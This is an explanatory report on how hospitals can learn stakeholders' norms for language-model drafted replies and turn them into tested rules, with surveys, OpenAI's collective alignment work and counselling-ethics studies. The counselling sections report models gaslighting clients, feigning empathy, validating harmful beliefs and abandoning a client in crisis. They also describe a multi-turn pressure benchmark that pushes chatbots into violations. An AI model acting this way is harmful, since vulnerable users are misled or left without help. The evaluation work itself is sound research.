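| Profession | Germany | Spain | United States | Average of the three countries |
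|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropologists (57) | At least 75% | At least 75% | At least 75% | 81% |
| Medical professionals (170) | 35% | 47% | 57% | 46% |
| NLP specialists (121) | No significant majority | No significant majority | No significant majority | 39% |

The difference between anthropologists and the other professions is large and appears in all three countries. The difference between countries is less certain. The team reports a significant gap between American and German medical professionals, but the published percentages imply a p value of about 0.02. This is slightly above the Bonferroni threshold for three pairs of countries, which would be 0.017. The true gap could be from about 4 to 40 percentage points.

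Besides nationality, the medical groups also differed in graduation year and qualifications. The German respondents had graduated in 2019 on average, and the Americans in 2015. In Spain, 24 of 57 had a doctorate or a higher qualification, compared with four of 53 in the United States. As a possible explanation for the gap, the team notes that American medical articles discuss culture most often, followed by Spanish and then German ones, the same order as in the survey. With only three countries, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

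Native speakers checked the translations, which makes a misunderstanding between languages less likely. The bigger problem is the choice respondents were given. Of the 44 relevant comments they left, 13 mainly argued that the medical content should stay the same while how it is explained may change, which neither option offered. Another eight objected that language and culture are not the same. Bui and colleagues also note that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

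A Spanish-speaking patient at an American hospital, for example, probably needs an explanation in familiar terms that also follows the hospital's guidelines. Guidelines vary between countries. For osteoporosis, American doctors use a risk calculator with about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. The model could not infer from the patient's language which calculator to use. A follow-up survey should therefore have separate questions about medical content, style of explanation and local guidelines. It should also include patients, whom this study did not survey as a group.

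The team also had 11 language models answer as members of each profession and country. The models' answers were close to those of the real anthropologists. But when the models answered as medical professionals, 84% of their answers favoured the same response in every language, compared with 54% of the real professionals' answers. They also did not reproduce the variation between countries. A hospital that used simulated clinicians would therefore have overestimated how much real clinicians agree.

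### What patients and clinicians mean by oversight

Patients and clinicians can use the same words for different norms. Yang's survey in Chinese hospitals found such a difference for privacy, and a study of Parkinson's disease found one for human oversight. The Parkinson's study, *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025), used separate online workshops to cover the same topics with 11 patients and six clinicians from several European countries. The AI in the study predicts the risk and course of the disease, partly from smartphone and smartwatch data, and is not a language model.

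Patients and clinicians both wanted a person to supervise the AI. Patients mostly talked about reassurance, and one said it was good to know that "you're not being treated only by a machine". Clinicians talked more about responsibility, and one compared AI to a CT scanner, which nobody blames when a doctor misreads a scan.

These reasons could lead to different rules. Naming a responsible doctor under every drafted reply would settle who answers for mistakes, even if the doctor had only glanced at the text. But it would give patients the reassurance they want only if the doctor had read the text carefully.

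The comparison between patients and clinicians is limited because the patients' workshops lasted two hours and the clinicians' only one, and the two sets were held eight months apart. All participants also needed good English and a basic understanding of AI. Technical experts took part in the discussions, which may have influenced what others said. In one workshop, a patient expected AI to make diagnosis fairer because an algorithm has no prejudice, and a technical expert described racial bias in American healthcare algorithms.

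Researchers with more time can interview people individually. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 102 people about technology that infers mental states from sensors, rather than about language models. The interviewers wrote separate guides for adolescent patients, caregivers, clinicians, developers and scholars, but every guide covered the same subjects. Developers worried more than the other groups about unreliable data from consumer devices. The interviewers asked every group about data and accuracy, so this difference is less likely to come from the questions. However, the adolescents and caregivers came from the same families, so their views are not independent.

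### Young people and AI companions

Young people may have different norms from the adults who write the rules for them, but most of the available figures describe how young people use AI, not what they think is acceptable. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

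Young people may use AI companions without approving of them, just as clinicians may use language models without approving of them, so the 33% does not mean that a third of young people approve of AI companions. To find the norm, researchers would have to ask users and non-users what a companion ought to do, for example whether it should remind people that it is a machine or direct them to an adult when they mention self-harm.

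Comparisons between countries also need care. Nearly half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. The companions may suit Australians better, or people in the two countries may use rating scales differently or expect different things from a friend. Researchers could check this by having everyone rate the same short description of a fictional companion. If Poles rated it lower too, differences in scale use or expectations would explain some of the gap.

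Age groups are just as hard to compare across surveys. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts significant emotional or social involvement with AI at 27% among American adults who use the internet. Gallup asked a different question, so the two figures do not show that young people are keener on AI companions than adults.

### How norms change over time

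Growing use of language models can change a norm even if nobody argues for the change, because people's expectations depend partly on what they see others do. Patients may come to assume that a model helped with every message and stop caring whether they are told, or they may run into mistakes and want more checks.

Both large patient surveys described above date from 2023, so they are more useful as baselines than as descriptions of opinion in late 2026. Busch and colleagues have made their study materials available, so any hospital can ask the same questions.

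Researchers can measure change with a *repeated cross-sectional survey*, which puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, or a *panel study*, which returns to the same people. Suppose the share of patients who accept drafted replies without disclosure rises from 40% to 50%. Both methods would show the rise, but only a panel would show which patients changed their minds and in which direction. The rise could mean that 10% of patients came to accept the practice and nobody moved the other way, or that 30% came to accept it while 20% turned against it, which should worry the hospital much more.

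A panel can also show whether loneliness or AI use came first. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but a single survey cannot show which led to the other. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. These results do not prove that either causes the other, since something else, such as a divorce, could lead to both.

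People drop out of panels, and those who dislike the technology may drop out first. Answering questions about disclosure can also make patients look for a notice they would otherwise have ignored. New samples avoid both problems, but the people who use the portal may change from year to year. If more young patients join, average acceptance could rise or fall without anyone changing their mind.

A hospital can combine the two methods by surveying 600 patients each year, half from the previous year's sample and half new. If returning and new patients answer differently, dropout or repeated questioning may be the reason. The wording should stay the same from year to year. When a question becomes outdated, for one year the hospital can give a random half of respondents the old version and the rest the new one, to tell a change in wording from a change in the norm.

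## Turning findings into rules for deployment

By this stage the hospital has a list of norms, the conditions people attach to them and some idea of who disagrees. A doctor with a draft on the screen still needs a rule. The hospital can get from a norm to a rule in five steps:

1. State the norm with its conditions, as in "When a drafted reply contains test results, a doctor ought to read it before the patient receives it".
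2. Decide whether the rule belongs in the model's behaviour, the design of the product, staff procedure or the law.
3. Write the rule so that two people who check the same case will reach the same answer.
4. Test it before patients depend on it.
5. Monitor what happens, and revise the rule on a fixed date or after a serious failure.

People skip the second step most often. Telling a model to make sure a doctor reads its drafts does not work, because the model cannot make the doctor read them.

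| Where the rule applies | What it suits | Example for drafted replies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | What the text may contain | A draft must not claim that the doctor has examined a scan unless the record confirms it | Models do not follow instructions every time |
| Product design | Steps that nobody should be able to skip | The portal holds back drafts with test results until a doctor approves them | Staff may click "approve" without reading |
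| Staff procedure | Judgement, and cover for absent colleagues | The duty doctor takes over drafts that nobody has approved | Busy staff may ignore it |
| Law | Protections that should not depend on a hospital's goodwill | Hospitals must tell patients when nobody has checked a message | It is slow to change |

AI companies make similar distinctions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, is separate from its usage policies, monitoring and product features. Under the Spec, users can change defaults such as tone but cannot override hard rules. A hospital could likewise let doctors choose how formal the drafts are but not let them turn off the check on test results. The Spec also illustrates many principles with two short responses to a difficult request, one that follows the principle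 and one that breaks it, which is a good way to make a rule checkable.

### A rule, a test and a stop condition

The rule and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a survey has confirmed that most patients expect a doctor to read test results first. The hospital could write:

*If a language model has drafted a reply that states or interprets a test result, the portal must not send the reply until a doctor who can see that result has approved the text. After 24 hours without approval, the portal must pass the draft to the duty doctor. It must never send the draft automatically.*

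The hospital has to define "interprets a test result" to include sentences such as "your numbers look fine". The rule requires a doctor's approval because the portal can record a click but not whether the doctor paid attention. The hospital therefore also needs to run tests.

A hospital can test whether its software recognises the drafts to which a rule applies, such as those containing test results. Two clinicians could label a random sample of drafts, and the hospital could count how many of the drafts with test results the software missed. If the software misses none of 299 such drafts, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With no misses in only 50 such drafts, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the software misses fewer than 6%.

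The hospital should also test whether doctors notice mistakes. In a practice session without real patients, doctors could check drafts to which a colleague has added errors, such as a wrong unit or an overlooked abnormal value. If they approve 30 of 100 faulty drafts, the rule protects patients much less than patients expect. The hospital should set the pass mark before the session.

It also needs a *stop condition*, a result that obliges it to switch the tool off. One condition could be that any reply with test results reaches a patient without approval. Another could depend on a weekly check of 100 randomly chosen replies that doctors have already approved:

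| Faulty replies that trigger a stop | Chance of a stop each week if 1% of replies are faulty | Chance of a stop each week if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more out of 100 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more out of 100 | 2% | 74% |

If the hospital considers a 1% error rate tolerable, the stricter condition will cause about four unnecessary stops a year and the looser one about one. But the looser condition will miss a 5% error rate in about one week out of four. For test results, the stricter condition seems worth the extra stops. The hospital should name the person who can order a stop and make sure doctors have time to write the replies themselves afterwards. Otherwise managers will be reluctant to order one.

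After the launch, the hospital should track complaints, waiting times, and approvals that took only a few seconds. If patients now wait three days to hear that a result is normal, the hospital should ask them whether the rule should cover normal results.

### Looking for risks that nobody has mentioned

The rule about test results covers a harm that somebody had already thought of. To look for other harms, the hospital could use the questions that Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed in *It's a conversation, not a quiz* for using language models in public health. They ran 90-minute online sessions with ten health professionals and ten members of the public on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence. The members of the public who discussed opioid use disorder or partner violence had experienced it themselves. Participants saw answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview,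 then listed what could go wrong for individuals, relationships, communities and society.

The team sorted the answers into a *risk taxonomy* with four dimensions and wrote reflection questions for each. For each dimension, the table gives one risk, one shortened question and, in the last column, a suggested hospital response.

| Dimension | Risk | Reflection question | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
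| Individual behaviour | The tool mishandles an emergency | When must it redirect people to professional help? | Send messages that mention chest pain or self-harm straight to a nurse |
| Human-centred care | Patients doubt whether an answer comes from the doctor's own knowledge | How should providers explain their use of AI? | Test the wording of the notice with patients |
| Information ecosystem | People who read poorly get less out of the tool | How can it help users with limited reading skills? | Have such patients explain a draft in their own words |
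| Technology accountability | Nobody knows who is responsible for a bad outcome | Which regulations apply, and where are the gaps? | Name a responsible doctor for each reply |

The team asked participants only about negative consequences, so the taxonomy cannot show whether a tool does more good than harm. The questions also have no pass mark, and a committee could discuss all of them without changing anything. The hospital could prevent this by recording, for each question, the answer, the person responsible, and either the resulting rule or the reason there is none.

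### Why approval does not make a practice right

Hiding the language model's role could be wrong even if most patients were content with it.

People sometimes approve of an answer because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Zhou and colleagues showed participants an answer about the benefits of long-term opioid use for chronic pain. It listed pain relief, physical function and quality of life but did not adequately explain the risks. An expert said its tone was perhaps the most positive she had ever seen in material on the subject. None of the four participants with lived experience in the opioid group raised a concern. That is a small sample, but the problem is general, since patients often ask a medical question precisely because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

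A majority can also approve of a practice that wrongs a minority. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", meaning that they can override what would satisfy most people. If a patient is entitled to know how the hospital produces advice about her care, she keeps that entitlement even if other patients do not care. Professional duties work similarly. A doctor must correct a wrong dose in a draft even if patients love the draft's tone, and must keep a patient's secrets even if most other patients would not mind sharing theirs.

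A survey can show that people accept a practice, but a hospital that concludes the practice is right must also assume that acceptance is enough to make it right. That assumption is plausible when deciding where to put a notice on a page, and much less plausible when deciding whether to hide the model's role.

The main reply is that rules made without the people they affect miss what those people know and lack legitimacy. Zhou's sessions on partner violence support the first point. Someone had asked whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time, and the model answered that such relationships can change if both partners are committed. Professionals and survivors both objected that the answer overlooked possible abuse. One survivor added that an abuser could use it as "a cudgel" against a partner who needs to leave, a risk that a panel of doctors might never have considered.

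Legitimacy matters because patients have to live with the rules, and professionals can be wrong about their own duties. Many doctors once thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An appeal to professional duty can also protect the profession's interests.

The reply is a strong argument for involving patients, but not for letting a majority decide everything. Rights and duties limit which rules the hospital may adopt, and within those limits the people affected should have a real say. Patients' votes should not determine whether the hospital may hide the model's role, but they could determine when and how it tells them. The hospital also needs to learn from patients to respect their right to be told, since only they can show whether they understand the notice. If the hospital overrides a majority, it should publish its reasons and let people challenge them.

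### How OpenAI used the views of 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to bring public views into the Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 English-reading people across 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 requests on contested subjects and explained each ranking. They did not review the Spec itself.

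To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, as the automated method had not, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

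OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives examples of what happened to the proposals:

| Outcome | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its subject, including a specific politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them | It clarified the existing rule |
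| Deferred | Allow erotica for consenting adults | It matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but needed more research and safeguards |
| Not adopted | Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | It risked individualised political targeting on a large scale |

OpenAI made the final decisions through its internal review, weighing the public's preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. It did not show participants the final proposals. According to its 2026 account, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

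The participants had little control over the deferred proposal. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025 but shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the three groups in its title. A large share of the participants had supported such content, but they had no part in the decision to shelve it.

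Rejecting tailored political content is easier to defend. Participants judged one response at a time, and a message that seems harmless on its own could do damage if a campaign sent a million versions of it. But OpenAI did not ask participants to consider that risk. The company could have explained it and asked them again, or put the question to a citizens' jury.

OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model's 80% agreement with people may therefore be partly due to its having learned what people like. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, we could learn little about the Spec from that figure.

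### What a shorter list leaves out

Participants in the same exercise also rated criteria for a good response and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these into checklists for 986 requests. One request came from a manager who considered women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full checklist for this request includes a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that does not scold the manager. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria and contains neither, so anyone who read only that version would not know that participants had asked for both.

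The scoring method also involves a choice about whose views count. In the full version, the weight of a criterion is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10. This protects unusual views, but it also lets one person with a strong opinion have as much influence as 16 people with moderate ones.

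To check the scores, the team had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the response with the higher score in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better, since the criteria reflect the participants' biases and may conflict with principles such as safety. A hospital that writes a checklist for drafted replies should also keep the full list of criteria and have someone review each one it leaves off the checklist.

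### Fifteen violations in AI counselling

Researchers can also start from professional duties instead of public preferences. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues studied language models instructed to act as counsellors. From May 2023 to October 2024, seven trained peer counsellors held 110 sessions in which they took the client's role. They improved the instructions as they went and discussed problems in weekly meetings. Three licensed psychologists then evaluated 27 simulated sessions based on public transcripts.

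The team compared the problems with professional codes, mainly the American Psychological Association's, and sorted them into 15 ethical violations under five themes.

| Theme | Violations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissing lived experience | The model labelled very different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking" |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Overlong replies; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting | It reinforced a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born |
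| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion | It wrote, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | A system flagged accounts of abuse by women but not similar accounts of abuse by men |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Depending on users to spot errors; mishandling crises; exceeding its competence; abandoning clients | It turned away a distressed client without giving a crisis number |

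The list shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. The models, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and included early versions of Claude 3 and Llama 3, are also far behind current ones. The simulated sessions cannot show how a client would have reacted to the model. The team took real conversations between clients and human counsellors and had a model write the counsellor's next reply at each point, so the clients were always responding to a person.

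Not all 15 violations call for a rule about the model. Some users don't know enough about therapy to correct a bad answer, which is a reason to change the product or restrict who uses it. Handing a user in crisis over to a person requires staff who can take over.

Experts can also want things that are hard to combine. One psychologist called the models' simulated empathy an ethical violation. Another objected that a model had abandoned a client, and wanted it to give a crisis number "with empathy and compassion". Patients may agree with the second psychologist, since participants in the Duke experiment felt more cared for by the model's text. A rule might satisfy both psychologists by allowing "That sounds very hard" but forbidding "I know how you feel", which claims an experience the model may not have. Researchers could interview people in distress to find out whether the permitted sentence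 would comfort them.

### From professional codes to test conversations

Iftikhar and colleagues observed models and then looked for duties the models had broken. *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead started with 106 principles from five Chinese legal and professional documents, including the Mental Health Law and the Chinese Psychological Society's code of ethics. GPT-4.1 wrote scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with one of the principles, and two experts scored them. The resulting test, MindEth-Bench, has 1,058 scenarios in Chinese.

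In each scenario, a language model plays a user who keeps pressing the chatbot for up to 15 turns. It has ten strategies, such as claiming that the matter is urgent or that the user trusts only the chatbot. Before each new message, software tries out up to 20 possible exchanges to find a strategy that leads to a violation. An LLM judge checks every reply, and the conversation ends at the first violation it detects. The table shows five of the nine models.

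| Model | Violation in the first reply | Violation at any point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| ChatCounselor, a model specialised for mental health | 66.7% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5, the newest of the nine models, did best, although OpenAI has since released stronger ones. For every model, testing only the first reply would have missed many violations. The hospital should therefore test what its tool drafts when a patient writes back, "Please, just tell me if it's cancer."

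The percentages depend on how hard the simulated user tries to elicit violations. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 55.7% to 31.0% when the software chose strategies at random. As Wang and colleagues point out, the percentages do not measure how often violations happen in ordinary use.

The judge's mistakes matter too, especially for the best model. Two experts checked 100 conversations. The published accuracy figures imply that the judge found 58 of the 65 conversations with a violation, but also flagged six of the 35 without one. If it made the same errors with GPT-5.5 and v is the true share of conversations with a violation, then:

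0.31 = (58/65) × v + (6/35) × (1 − v)

This gives a v of about 19%, well below the reported 31%. The same correction lowers Qwen3-32B's result only slightly, from 56% to 54%. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is rough because it uses only 35 conversations, but a hospital comparing good models should have people check many more of the conversations that a judge flags.

Violations were most common in consent, service arrangements and crisis management. Some duties in these areas assume a human professional or an institution, a problem that Mittal and colleagues also found with community norms. For example, a chatbot cannot arrange emergency cover, so the company that runs it has to.

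Some researchers doubt that a test score can represent good care. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) drew 17 features of good therapy from ten guidance documents used in the United States and Britain. They tested models on only some of these, such as not stigmatising clients and not going along with delusions, and chose not to create a benchmark because "therapy is not a multiple choice test". Their caution is sensible because a model that passes such a test may still lack features of good care that the test leaves out, although one that fails is probably unsafe for the purpose.

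All three teams relied on professional standards and experts, and none asked patients which duties matter most. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that future work should involve patients.

### Laws and clinic procedures

The law may already set some of a hospital's rules for deployment. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a person. Messages are exempt if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed them.

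This exemption lets a human check substitute for disclosure. Many patients may accept that, but although a check reduces errors, it doesn't tell patients how the hospital produced the message or let them object, as a notice would. Under the invented rule above, a California hospital could legally send doctor-approved test results without a notice, but it would still have to decide whether it owes patients one.

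Illinois regulates AI in therapy more strictly. As Iftikhar and colleagues summarise HB1806, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with patients directly, and licensed professionals must oversee any treatment recommendations it generates. The duty of oversight therefore falls on people who can lose their licences. Iftikhar and colleagues suggest further measures, such as certification for AI systems marketed for mental health, regular audits and penalties.

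The account of the Illinois law does not describe any consultation or evidence behind it. The text of a legal requirement cannot show what patients expect, so a hospital should check who gave evidence to the legislators before treating a law as a record of public norms.

Clinics can also build clinician review into the product. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool based on GPT-4 for treating newborns at public hospitals in Kenya. Clinicians must acknowledge, change or reject each recommendation before they can continue, and the software records what they do. Every recommendation links to the relevant page of the national guidelines. Staff had to score at least 80% on a test before using the tool.

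After ten months, 26 of the 33 staff members surveyed (79%) rated human oversight as very or extremely important, and about half named overdependence on the technology as their main concern. Clinicians had helped design the tool, but the survey was conducted after the review step was in place, so it shows that staff supported the rule but doesn't establish how the rule originated.

### Whether such rules reduce harm

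None of these studies shows that a rule derived from stakeholders' views reduced harm. The Kenyan study comes closest, because it has a rule, real patients and a record of what staff did. Specialists reviewed 118 of the tool's recommendations and rated 12 (10%) as incorrect, meaning that they were potentially unsafe or contradicted the guidelines. But the specialists did not examine whether staff had followed the recommendations. The software's log should show how many of these 12 recommendations clinicians rejected, and publishing that number would be a simple way to learn whether the clinicians' review works.

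The odds that staff followed the guidelines rose by 5% a month during the study. The study had no control group, and Kuria and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the tool. Even if the tool caused the rise, the review step may have contributed nothing.

A hospital could get better evidence by introducing its rule in randomly chosen departments first and comparing how often harmful errors reach patients. It would need about 4,700 messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and more if some doctors are much more careful than others. If leaving out the doctor's check on test results would be unethical, the hospital could keep that check everywhere and randomise a rule it is unsure about, such as whether a nurse or a doctor checks replies about side effects.
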